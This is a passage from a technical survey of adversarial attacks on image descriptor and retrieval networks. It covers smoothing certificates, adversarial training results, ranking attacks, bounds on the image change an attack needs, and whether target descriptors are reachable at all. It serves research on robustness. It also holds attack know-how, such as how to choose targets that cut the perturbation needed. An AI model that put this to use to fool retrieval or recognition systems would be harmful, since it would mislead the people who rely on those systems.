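Two nearby images produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averaged descriptors can't differ much. If f has descriptors of length 1, then g has a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, whatever the network's layers are. The averaged descriptor is generally shorter than 1, and scaling it back to length 1 would increase the constant.

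Let M be the query's distance to the nearest item of a wrong class minus its distance to the nearest item of the right class. RetrievalGuard's certified radius is

2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + M/8),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is slightly better than M/(2C). The following values come from these formulas, using the four noise levels that Wu and colleagues tested.

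| σ | Constant of g | Certified radius at M = 0.5 | Radius at the largest possible margin, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.031 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.079 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.35 |

Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by one step has an ℓ2 size of 1.52, which even the last row doesn't reach with a perfect margin. Noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation as large as the whole range of pixel values and hides most of the picture. On a collection of 120,053 product photographs, Wu and colleagues found, as expected, that more noise certified larger radii but made retrieval less accurate. Training the original network on noisy images helped at every noise level.

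Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, here 99%. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took about three minutes on an Nvidia Tesla P40. To allow for sampling error, they subtracted 0.068 from the estimated margin when using 100,000 copies and 0.22 when using 10,000. Because of this subtraction, about 4% of images lost their certificate with 100,000 copies and 14% with 10,000. The stored images need averaged descriptors too. At three minutes each, a million of them would take almost six years on one such processor.

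*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to networks that classify an image by its distance to a typical descriptor for each class. It derives a Lipschitz bound and an ℓ2 certificate for descriptors of length 1.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training aims for the same stability but does not provide a known Lipschitz constant. Panum and colleagues trained descriptors by comparing pairs or triples of images, as is usual in metric learning, but altered one image of the same class in each comparison to increase the training loss. They used a one-step attack to limit the extra computation. They tested the networks with five-step PGD, which pushed each query's descriptor away from its nearest neighbour of the same class. The table gives the share of queries whose nearest neighbour had the right class, before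 and after an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Collection | Ordinary training, before → after | Adversarial training, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 59.1% → 3.9% | 58.2% → 20.3% |
| CARS196 (cars) | 74.0% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 35.7% |
| SOP (products) | 71.8% → 0.7% | 66.7% → 53.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most about five points, much less than LipSim's loss relative to DreamSim, although the tasks differ. The results under attack are not guarantees. Five steps are a weak test compared with the 200 that Croce and colleagues used against adversarially trained CLIP. The results also depend on which attack is used. Panum and colleagues also trained networks against ℓ2 changes of size 4. On the product photographs, PGD at that size reduced the score to 51.6%, while Carlini-Wagner, another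 standard attack, reduced it only to 63.2%.

Panum and colleagues expect adversarial training to lower the Lipschitz constant C, and their lemma would give a certificate if a value of C were proven. But training on attacked images shows only that the attacks used in training move the descriptors less, which doesn't prove an upper bound on C. The bound would also have to be very small. The lemma certifies an ℓ2 change of size 4 only if C is at most an eighth of the margin. With descriptors of length 1, the margin is at most 2, so C would have to be 0.25 or less even for a perfectly separated query, and about 0.06 or less for a margin of 0.5.

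## Why can a short move in feature space need a large change to the image?

The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity only in the network's most responsive direction. If an attacker needs to move the descriptor in a direction where the network barely responds, even a short move requires a large change to the image.

### What each direction costs

The required image change is easiest to calculate for a linear descriptor, f(x) = Jx, because its Jacobian J is the same for every image. J has m rows, one per descriptor entry, and n columns, one per pixel value. If no row is a linear combination of the others (J has full row rank) and pixel values have no limits, every feature move d is possible, and many different image changes produce it.

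Any such change splits into a combination of the rows of J and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on the descriptor and only makes the change longer, so the shortest change leaves it out:

v = J⁺d = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d,

where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J.

The length of v depends on the direction of d. The singular value decomposition of J gives m perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value σ_i, which is how far the descriptor moves in that direction per unit of the most suitable image change. If d has components c₁ to c_m in these directions, then

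‖J⁺d‖₂² = (c₁/σ₁)² + … + (c_m/σ_m)².

The cost therefore lies between ‖d‖₂/σ_max and ‖d‖₂/σ_min. The lower limit is the Lipschitz bound, which does not depend on σ_min at all.

The earlier gradient example, with three pixel values and two descriptor entries, has singular values of 2.45 and 1. Its descriptor had to move by (0.3, −0.1), a length of 0.316. The smallest image change that produces this move exactly is (0.133, −0.183, 0.083), which has length 0.242. A descriptor move of length 0.316 would need an image change of length 0.129 in the most sensitive direction and 0.316 in the least sensitive one.

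A single direction with a small singular value can dominate the average image change. For a unit move in a random feature direction, the mean squared image change is the mean of 1/σ_i². If all 1,024 singular values are 1, every unit move needs an image change of size 1. If one of them drops to 0.001, the root-mean-square image change rises to about 31, while the Lipschitz bound stays at 1.

For a real network, the singular values at the source image describe only the first small steps, as Sabour and colleagues' linearised attack on CaffeNet showed. If the descriptor has a fixed length, one singular value is always zero because no change to the image can change that length.

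### The nearest target may not be the cheapest

Take a descriptor with two entries, computed from two pixel values:

f(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂).

The source image is at the origin, so its descriptor is (0, 0). The query's descriptor is (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1, and the attacker needs to reduce this distance to 0.9. The shortest move in feature space goes straight toward the query, has length 0.1 and ends at (0.06, 0.08). To make this move, the attacker must change x₁ by 0.006 and x₂ by 0.8, for a total image change of 0.80.

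The attacker can instead move only the first entry, to 0.188, which makes the distance to the query √(0.412² + 0.8²), or 0.9, as required. This feature move is almost twice as long, but it needs an image change of only 0.019. The Lipschitz bound is 0.1/10 = 0.01, so the longer move needs an image change about twice the bound, and the shorter one needs a change 80 times the bound.

Furon makes the general point that aiming at the nearest acceptable vector reduces the feature distortion but not necessarily the input distortion. An attacker who cares about the image should solve a different problem:

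minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to ‖f(x′) − q‖₂ ≤ t,

where q is the query's descriptor and t is the distance that gives the desired rank.

For a linear descriptor, the solution moves each component a fraction σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ) of the way to the query, with λ chosen so that the final distance is exactly t. In the example, λ is about 220, so the first entry moves 31% of the way and the second about 0.005%. This requires only 0.02% less distortion than moving the first entry alone. The penalised attack described earlier has the same solution if its target vector is the query's descriptor. Aiming at the query with a suitable penalty is therefore better than matching the nearest acceptable vector exactly, although the search can still stall on a real network.

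The saving shrinks when the attacker needs a closer match, as the same example shows for other values of t.

| Distance required | Lipschitz bound | Cheapest image change | Image change for the straight move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.0088 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.057 | 1.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Reducing the distance from 0.8 to 0.75 makes the smallest sufficient image change almost nine times larger. Matching the first entry perfectly still leaves a distance of 0.8, so any closer match requires moving the second entry, which the image affects very weakly. A modest improvement in rank can therefore require only a small image change on a network where a near-exact match requires a very large one.

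### Attacking the order directly

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, do without a target vector. They write the desired order as a set of inequalities between distances. To raise an item x′ for a set of queries, they minimise

Σ_q Σ_z max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(q)‖₂ − ‖f(z) − f(q)‖₂),

where q runs over the queries and z over the collection. A term is positive while item z is closer to the query than x′ is, and zero once x′ has overtaken it. The rank itself would be useless as an objective because it changes in whole steps and has no gradient between them.

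With a single query, Zhou and colleagues' attack takes the same steps as an ordinary targeted attack aimed at the query's descriptor, until x′ ranks first. Moving x′ doesn't change the other items' distances to the query, so every positive term in the loss has the same gradient, that of the distance between x′ and the query. The number of positive terms changes only the size of the total gradient, and their PGD uses only its signs. With several queries, the two attacks differ because queries for which x′ already ranks first no longer contribute to the gradient, and the others contribute in proportion to the number of items still ahead of x′.

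The table gives the average position of the attacked item as a percentage of the list, where 0% is the top. The queries were random, so the average was 50% before the attack.

| Collection | ε | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.01 | 44.6% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 2.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Product photographs | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
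| Product photographs, adversarially trained network | 0.01 | 7.5% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

One altered photograph could rank near the top for ten unrelated queries, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.01. With the same limit on pixel changes, the reverse attack moved images near the top of one query's results from 1.9% to 99.7% of the way down the list. Adversarial training helped defend against these attacks, but the share of unaltered queries with a correct first result fell from 63.1% to 46.4%.

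Altering a query can spoil its other results, so Zhou and colleagues add a second term to the attack's objective that keeps the five best original matches near the top. With this term and ε = 0.01, the altered query raised one randomly chosen product photograph to an average position 4.8% from the top of the ranking, but raised a set of ten only to 25.8%.

These experiments fix the pixel budget and measure the rank, so they don't give the smallest image change needed for a particular rank. An attacker can estimate this minimum by lowering the budget until the attack fails.

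### What would put a ceiling on the cost?

To conclude that a short feature move needs only a small image change, one needs an inequality in the opposite direction to the Lipschitz bound:

dist(x, f⁻¹(y)) ≤ κ‖y − f(x)‖₂.

Here f⁻¹(y) is the set of all images with descriptor y, and the left side is the distance from x to the nearest of them. If the inequality holds with the same κ for all images near a given image and all vectors near its descriptor, f is metrically regular there. *Metrically Regular Generalized Equations* (2017) explains that this is useful in numerical work because the remaining error of an approximate solution bounds the distance to an exact one.

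A linear descriptor has this property exactly when every vector is reachable, and its smallest κ is 1/σ_min. In the two-entry example κ is 10, so the straight move of 0.1 needs an image change of at most 1, and the actual change was 0.80. The lower bound from the Lipschitz constant and the upper bound from κ differ by a factor of σ_max/σ_min, which is 100 here.

A theorem by Graves gives a local upper bound on the image change needed when the network isn't linear. *Metric Regularity* (Ioffe, 2015) includes a short proof. Suppose that within a distance R of the source image, the network differs from a linear map by an error with Lipschitz constant e, and that σ_min of the linear map is larger than e. Then for any positive g below σ_min − e and any s below R, image changes of size at most s can reach every descriptor within gs of the source's descriptor. A move shorter than gR therefore needs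 an image change of at most 1/g times its length.

For example, if σ_min = 0.1, e = 0.05 and R = 0.5, then g can be 0.04. Any feature move shorter than 0.02 can then be made with an image change at most 25 times as long as the move.

The proof builds the altered image by solving the linear problem, measuring how far the real descriptor still is from its target, and solving the problem again for the remainder. In this example, each round removes nearly half of the remaining distance. The proof assumes that the image can change in every direction, but a black pixel can't become darker. It also requires the weakest of a thousand or more directions to be stronger than the error of the linear approximation, which is a demanding condition for a deep network.

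A global guarantee needs a similar condition at every image. *Universality of Lipschitz quotients and the curve-flat index* (2026) defines a co-Lipschitz map as one with a fixed κ such that, from any starting image, changes of size at most κr reach every vector within r of the current one. *Hadamard-Lévy Theorems For Maps Taking Values in a Finite Dimensional Space* (2025) sketches the proof of the Hadamard–Lévy theorem, which shows how local control can extend over a long distance. The proof draws a path to the target in the output space and solves a differential equation for an input path whose output follows it. If every singular value along the way is at least 1/κ, an image path chosen with the pseudo-inverse is at most κ times as long as the feature path. *Surjection and inversion for locally Lipschitz maps between Banach spaces* (2018) extends results of this kind to functions with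 corners, which matters for ReLU networks. The image path may still leave the range of valid pixel values, and then there may be no valid image that produces the target.

### Networks with a lower constant as well

Another way to get the missing inequality is to require a lower Lipschitz constant μ > 0 alongside the upper one:

μ‖u − v‖₂ ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ C‖u − v‖₂.

If some image x* has the target descriptor y, the left half gives ‖x* − x‖₂ ≤ ‖y − f(x)‖₂/μ. The lower constant alone doesn't ensure that x* exists, but surjectivity does, so the two together give κ = 1/μ.

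Requiring a lower constant is stronger than requiring metric regularity. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) points out that a lower constant makes the network invertible, since two different images can never have the same output. An ordinary descriptor can't satisfy this for all images because it has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values. Metric regularity requires only that some suitable image lies nearby, and it allows many others to share that image's descriptor.

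Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, built a network with both constants, called BiLipNet, whose input and output have the same number of entries. Each of its main layers computes F(x) = μx + H(x), where H is a small neural network, and satisfies

(F(u) − F(v)) · (u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖₂².

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so dividing by ‖u − v‖₂ gives the lower constant. The formula for the weights ensures that they always satisfy a matrix inequality related to the one in LipSDP, which guarantees both constants without a solver during training. Orthogonal layers between these layers add flexibility and preserve every distance. Multiplying the lower constants of the layers gives a lower constant for the whole network, and the same is true of the upper constants. Every output vector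 comes from exactly one input, which an iterative method finds.

Wang and colleagues put such components into a classifier and compared it with an older design that limits each weight matrix separately. The second column below gives each component's upper constant divided by its lower one, not the ratio for the whole classifier.

| Setting | Upper constant / lower constant | CIFAR-10 accuracy, older design | CIFAR-10 accuracy, BiLipNet |
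|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2.3 million | 76.7% | 86.2% |
| Medium | 494 | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| Tight | 18.6 | 62.7% | 84.5% |

At the tight setting, the constants of a component are 0.18 and 3.3, so moving its output by 0.1 requires changing its input by between 0.03 and 0.56. Bringing the constants this close together lowered BiLipNet's accuracy by about two percentage points. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) presents another design for controlling both constants.

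An invertible network without such control can have a very large κ. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which each layer multiplies one entry by 0.1 and adds a fixed number. Every target is reachable, but after six layers, changing that entry of the output by one millionth requires changing the input by 1.

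The same weakness appeared in Glow, an invertible image generator. Behrmann and colleagues computed Glow's output for an image and then tried to recover the image from it. This worked on CIFAR-10, the dataset Glow was trained on, but gave infinite errors for 37% of texture images and for every image of random noise. A second generator, Residual Flow, whose layers have limited Lipschitz constants, never gave an infinite error. Numerical rounding also contributes to these failures, so they don't measure how much an attack must change an image. They do show that a model can behave well on images like those it was trained on and still have very weak directions at other images.

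A descriptor that compresses images could still have a lower constant on a restricted set of them. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) tests this idea on the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The encoder flattened the sheet almost perfectly when it could stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1.2, but visibly warped it when the limit was above 2. Such a bound does not cover points away from the sheet, and an attacker can use images outside the set of ordinary photographs.

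### Very different images with nearly the same descriptor

Conversely, a large change to the image may not move the descriptor. If a linear descriptor maps 150,528 pixel values to 1,024 entries, at least 149,504 independent directions of image change have no effect on it. A Lipschitz constant doesn't rule this out, because it only sets an upper limit on how far the descriptor moves for a given change to the image.

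Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an invertible classifier in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). The network outputs class scores and a remainder that isn't used for classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They argue that ordinary classification training is partly responsible, because it doesn't require a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes.

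In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise model metamers, which are artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same internal vectors in a network as natural ones. People often couldn't recognise metamers made from the late layers of many vision and hearing networks. Some changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers more recognisable. This agrees with the images that Croce and colleagues obtained from CLIP by starting from plain grey.

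Invariance generally helps a targeted attacker, who needs only the nearest image with the right descriptor, not the target image itself. Suppose a linear descriptor maps n pixel values to m entries, and the difference between the source and target images points in a random direction. The smallest change that matches the target descriptor is then about √(m/n) times as long as that difference. For 1,024 entries and 150,528 pixel values, this is about 8%, regardless of the descriptor's singular values. Photographs don't differ in random directions, and training makes descriptors respond to the differences between them, so the true fraction may be considerably larger. The distance to the target image is always an upper limit on the change needed to match its descriptor, but there is no such limit for a target vector that isn't the descriptor of any image.

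### Do more pixels make attacks cheaper?

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied how the distortion an attack requires changes with image size. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 classifiers on three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each classifier, they measured the mean squared pixel change needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the images.

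The values below are distances, converted from squared errors, for the most robust classifier at each image size. Each cell gives the value for 64 × 64 pixels first, then the value for 400 × 400.

| Collection | Typical change per value, in steps of 255 | Total ℓ2 change | Targeted distance divided by untargeted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 1.95 → 1.50 |
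| Food | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 1.89 → 1.62 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 1.86 → 1.97 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as images get larger. The change per pixel value, which is closer to what a person might notice, does get smaller. The total ℓ2 change, which is the quantity in the Lipschitz bound, increased in all three collections because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. Distances between the photographs also grow with image size, so the total change still became smaller relative to them.

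Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, offer a possible mechanism. Natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, but three estimates of the number of independent ways these digits vary range from 13 to 38. Training doesn't teach a network how to respond to changes that never occur in its data, but the network's weights can still be sensitive to them. Haldar and colleagues prove that the change needed to fool a two-layer ReLU classifier shrinks as the gap between these two numbers grows. Their model keeps the distances between the underlying signals fixed as pixels are added, so the result doesn't conflict with the growing ℓ2 totals above.

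Forcing a particular wrong label required moving the image only moderately farther than forcing any wrong label. Averaged over target classes, the distance was 1.5 to 2 times as large across all the collections and image sizes, and it was up to 2.5 times as large for the hardest target class. The ratio mostly fell as image size increased, but for the generated pictures it dropped to about 1.5 at 128 pixels and then rose again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical noise in very small perturbations.

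They also prove that the relative extra distortion approaches zero as the number of pixel values grows, if each class occupies at least a fixed share V of all possible images and real images are spread out enough among them. Their measurements contradict the second condition. Real image classes occupy such a small and shrinking volume that the theorem's probability bound falls below zero, so the theorem can't explain the experiments.

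The results also concern class labels, which are much easier targets than descriptors. In the proof, the extra ℓ2 distance for a targeted attack is just over √(ln(1/V)/π), or about 1 when V is one thirtieth. Matching a descriptor with 1,024 entries might require each entry to fall within a tenth of its possible range. If the entries were independent, V would be 10⁻¹⁰²⁴ and the extra distance would be about 27. The experiments don't measure how the distortion needed for such a match changes with image size.

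## When does no image have the target descriptor?

Some target vectors are not the descriptor of any image, so no change to the image, however large, can produce them. A network f is surjective onto a space if every vector y in that space has an input x with f(x) = y. The vectors that have such an input form the reachable set.

The reachable set depends on which inputs the attacker may use. A theorem about surjectivity may allow any list of real numbers as input, but a valid image has values between 0 and 1, an ordinary file allows only 256 levels in that range, and a pixel budget keeps every value within ε of the source image. Each limit can only shrink the reachable set, so a network that is surjective over all real inputs may still have no valid image for most targets in an attack.

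Furon derives δ by assuming that the descriptor can move straight toward the query, but later notes that the required image may not exist because f may not be surjective.

### What rules a vector out?

The simplest obstacle is a ReLU at the end of the network, since its outputs are never negative. If the target has an entry of −0.3, every reachable vector differs from it by at least 0.3 in that entry. With two negative entries, −0.3 and −0.4, every reachable vector is at least √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away.

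Pixel values have a limited range, so the valid images form a closed and bounded set. The length of a continuous descriptor therefore has a maximum over valid images, and no valid image has a longer descriptor. If the descriptor has Lipschitz constant C, the descriptors of two valid 224 × 224 colour images are at most 388C apart, because the images are at most 388 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

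A third obstacle arises when a layer has more entries than the image has pixel values. If an image had one pixel value and its descriptor had two entries, the reachable set would be a curve in a plane, which has no area. For n pixel values and m entries, cutting the range of each pixel value into N equal parts divides the set of valid images into Nⁿ small cubes. Images in the same cube are at most √n/N apart, so their descriptors fit in a ball of radius C√n/N for some constant C, and the ball's volume is proportional to 1/Nᵐ. The balls' total volume is at most a constant times Nⁿ⁻ᵐ. If m is larger than n, this bound shrinks to zero as N grows, so the reachable set has zero volume and almost every vector lies outside it.

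A set with zero volume can still come close to every target, but only if the network is sensitive to changes in its input. In the one-pixel example, a curve that passes within 0.01 of every point in a square of side 1 must be at least about 50 long, because each unit of length covers a strip only 0.02 wide. The Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least about 50.

Finally, there are only finitely many image files of a given size, so their descriptors also form a set with zero volume. But a computer can store only finitely many targets too. If it stores 1,024 entries as 32-bit numbers, it can represent at most about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different targets. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible images, far more than the number of targets. The finite number of images is therefore no reason to expect that a stored target lacks a match.

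### Targets on the unit sphere

In the toy collection, the straight move ended inside the unit sphere, at a vector that no image can have as its descriptor. This happens on every straight line between two unit-length descriptors a and q. A point that lies a fraction s of the way along it has squared length

‖(1 − s)a + sq‖₂² = 1 − s(1 − s)‖a − q‖₂²,

which is less than 1 whenever a and q differ and s is strictly between 0 and 1.

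Suppose a and q are 60° apart, so their distance is 1, and the attacker has to reduce it to 0.926. The straight move has length 0.074 and ends at a vector of length 0.965, which is off the unit sphere. On the sphere, a distance of 0.926 corresponds to an angle of 55.2°, so the descriptor has to turn by 4.8°. This moves it by 0.084, which is 14% more than the straight move.

The difference matters if an attacker uses the end of the straight line as the target vector. The closest unit vector to that target points in the same direction and is still 0.942 from the query, so even a perfect search would end there and miss the required rank. The attacker can avoid this by aiming at the correct point on the sphere or at the query itself.

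For short moves, the move along the sphere is about 1/cos(θ/2) times as long as the straight one, where θ is the starting angle between the descriptors. This factor is 1.15 at 60° and 1.41 at 90°, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 180°.

### Does the number of entries explain Sabour's early layers?

Sabour and colleagues found layers near CaffeNet's input harder to match than FC7. Comparing two of these early layers tests whether the number of entries is responsible. Conv2, the second convolutional layer, has 186,624 entries, more than the input's 154,587 pixel values, so its reachable set has zero volume. Norm2, a normalisation layer that follows it, has only 43,264 entries. The table gives the remaining distance divided by the original distance, with ε in steps out of 255.

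| Layer and weights | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2, trained | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Conv2, random orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Norm2, random orthonormal | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

In the trained network, the two layers give almost identical results, although one has more than four times as many entries as the other. With random weights, the larger layer was harder to match. Conv3, the next convolutional layer, computes its 64,896 entries from Norm2's 43,264, so its reachable set also has zero volume. Yet the search came closer to its targets at Conv3 than at Norm2. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the relation between dimension and the distance reached is not straightforward.

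Every target was the descriptor of a real image, so none of the remaining distances can be explained by a target descriptor that no image has. They come from either the limit ε on pixel changes or a search that stalled. The distances fall steadily as ε grows, which points to the limit.

Early layers also keep more of the picture, so an image that matches the target there may have to look like the target. The reconstructions in the same paper fit this explanation. Sabour and colleagues altered an image to match a target at Conv3, and the picture they reconstructed from its Conv3 vector showed a mixture of source and target.

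### Which networks are surjective?

Until recently, the theory of surjectivity dealt mainly with networks designed to be invertible. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study the ordinary parts of modern networks. Their main positive result concerns layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. The length of the output vector never exceeds a fixed bound, whatever the length of the input vector.

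Most transformers normalise a vector before each attention or feedforward step and then add the result to the original vector. With LN for the normalisation and h for the step, the block computes

g(x) = x + h(LN(x)).

The proof that g is surjective takes only a few lines:

1. LN(x) stays in a bounded region and h is continuous, so h(LN(x)) never has a length greater than some number M.
2. An input x has the output y exactly when x = y − h(LN(x)).
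3. The right-hand side always lies within M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point in place. That point is an input with output y.

The argument is easy to picture when x and y are single numbers instead of vectors. The function x + h(LN(x)) differs from x by at most M, so it is below y when x < y − M and above y when x > y + M. Because it is continuous, it must equal y somewhere in between.

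The result holds for any weights and for vectors at many positions at once. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of such blocks can produce any set of output vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrate this on the language model GPT-2 by finding input vectors for which its last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained.

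Without the normalisation and the added input, the guarantee no longer holds. Jiang and Haghtalab call a type of network "almost always surjective" if, for all weights outside a set of zero volume, the set of outputs the network cannot produce also has zero volume. Two-layer ReLU networks do not meet this definition, because if all the weights from the hidden units to one output are positive, that output can never fall below its offset. Such weights fill a region of positive volume.

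Attention on its own also cannot produce every output. For example, suppose the inputs are two numbers, a₁ = 1 and a₂, and the second output is their average, with weights proportional to exp(−a₁a₂) and exp(−a₂²). If a₂ is large, positive or negative, almost all the weight goes to a₁, so the second output stays between about 0.47 and 1.17 for every a₂. The general proof covers the attention in language models, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, but image networks usually let every patch attend to every other.

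In these negative results, "not almost always surjective" means that the network fails to be surjective for some region of weights, which may be tiny. For example, with 100 hidden units and random signs, all the weights into a given output are positive with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A trained ReLU network may well be surjective, but its architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Why doesn't the positive theorem apply to pixels?

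The theorem assumes the attacker can choose every vector that enters the first block, with no limit on length. The matching input lies within M of the target y, so a long target needs a long input, which an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 may not be able to produce.

An image also has too few pixel values for an attacker to set those vectors freely. The largest DINOv3 turns each 16 by 16 colour patch, which has 768 values, into a vector of 4,096 entries, so the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 pixel image determine 1,048,576 entries. The sets of patch vectors that images can produce therefore occupy zero volume at the first block, and by the volume argument also at the last. This affects attacks on multimodal models that pass on all the patch vectors, because for almost any set of patch vectors an attacker might make up, no image produces it.

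The final value of the CLS token also stays within a fixed distance of its starting value, even if pixel values could be arbitrarily large. The token starts as a learned constant that the attacker can't change, and in blocks of the form above each step adds at most a fixed amount to it. Jiang and Haghtalab use the same reasoning to show that a language model can't produce some pairs of successive output vectors, whatever prompt vectors it is given. The model takes its first output as its next input, and the second output can differ from the first only by a bounded amount.

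Many vision transformers end with a layer normalisation. Jiang and Haghtalab give the set of vectors that such a layer can output. If we undo the learned scale and shift, the d entries of an output vector must sum to zero and their squares must sum to d. Scaling to length 1 then discards the length, which leaves part of the unit sphere. No theorem here establishes whether CLIP or DINO descriptors fill that part.

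The theorem does apply to some image generators, such as a diffusion model with a deterministic solver. The model starts from random noise that has as many entries as the output image, and these entries can be arbitrarily large. Every output image has some starting noise that produces it.

### Can a program decide whether an image exists?

For a small ReLU network, a program can go through each region of input space where the same units stay active and check which outputs the network produces there. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs and layers.

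*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding surjectivity, whether a network can produce every possible output, is NP-hard even for two layers and a single output. With one output, the reachable set is an interval, so the network is surjective exactly when its output is unbounded in both directions. A related task, checking that the output always stays within a given range, remains hard even when the inputs are limited to any set with positive volume, such as the images within a pixel budget.

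Surjectivity can be hard to decide even for a network with few inputs, if the network is deep. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that the problem is NP-hard for deep ReLU networks with two inputs but solvable in polynomial time for those with one.

The closest result to the attacker's problem, from *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), concerns a network whose only input is a number between 0 and 1. Deciding whether any input gives a prescribed output is NP-complete when each layer has four units and the number of layers can grow. The proof encodes the true and false values of a logic problem as base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The network processes the digits one by one and gives the prescribed output only if those values solve the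 problem.

That construction needs an input with many digits. A pixel value has only 256 levels, and a program could try them all, so for images the difficulty must come from the number of pixels.

All of these results concern the worst case, and a particular target may be easy to rule out. For example, no image has a descriptor with a negative entry if the descriptor is taken after a ReLU. The results also don't protect a defender, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets, a point Jiang and Haghtalab make about hardness results in general. Checking whether a given image has the target descriptor takes one pass through the network, but proving that no image has it may require searching all possible images.

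### Which targets does this affect?

If an attacker copies the descriptor of a real image, surjectivity doesn't matter, because that image has the descriptor. Producing it from the source image may still require a large change. A search attack also doesn't need an exact match, so it fails for lack of an image only if no reachable descriptor lies within distance t of the query.

The obstacle matters for invented targets, of which interpolated points are the simplest. Averaged face templates have the same defect when the descriptors have length 1. The average of k such descriptors, with an average cosine similarity of c between different ones, has squared length

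(1 + (k − 1)c) / k.

For 50 photographs and c = 0.7, the average has length 0.84, and every unit-length descriptor is at least 0.16 away from it. An attack that stops only when the distance falls below 0.1 would never stop, even if it matched the template's direction exactly. Measuring cosine similarity, or scaling the template to length 1, removes this particular problem. Rozsa and colleagues' attacks on averaged templates only had to come within a threshold, so they could succeed without an exact match.

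Text vectors are more troublesome targets for images. A network like CLIP is trained to place a photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions, which doesn't require the two vectors to coincide. Suppose all vectors had length 1, with a last entry of 0.5 for every image and −0.5 for every text. The cosine similarity between an image and a text could then never exceed 0.5, and their distance could never fall below 1. Search results would be unaffected, because the last entries would lower every image-text similarity by the same 0.25.

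Measurements show a large gap of this kind. Gupta and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.27 between photographs and their class captions on CLIP, which corresponds to an angle of 74° and a distance of 1.21. Yang and Zhou's best attacks reached a similarity of 0.63, or a distance of 0.86. These measurements don't establish whether any image has exactly the caption's vector.

### No image, none within the budget, or none found

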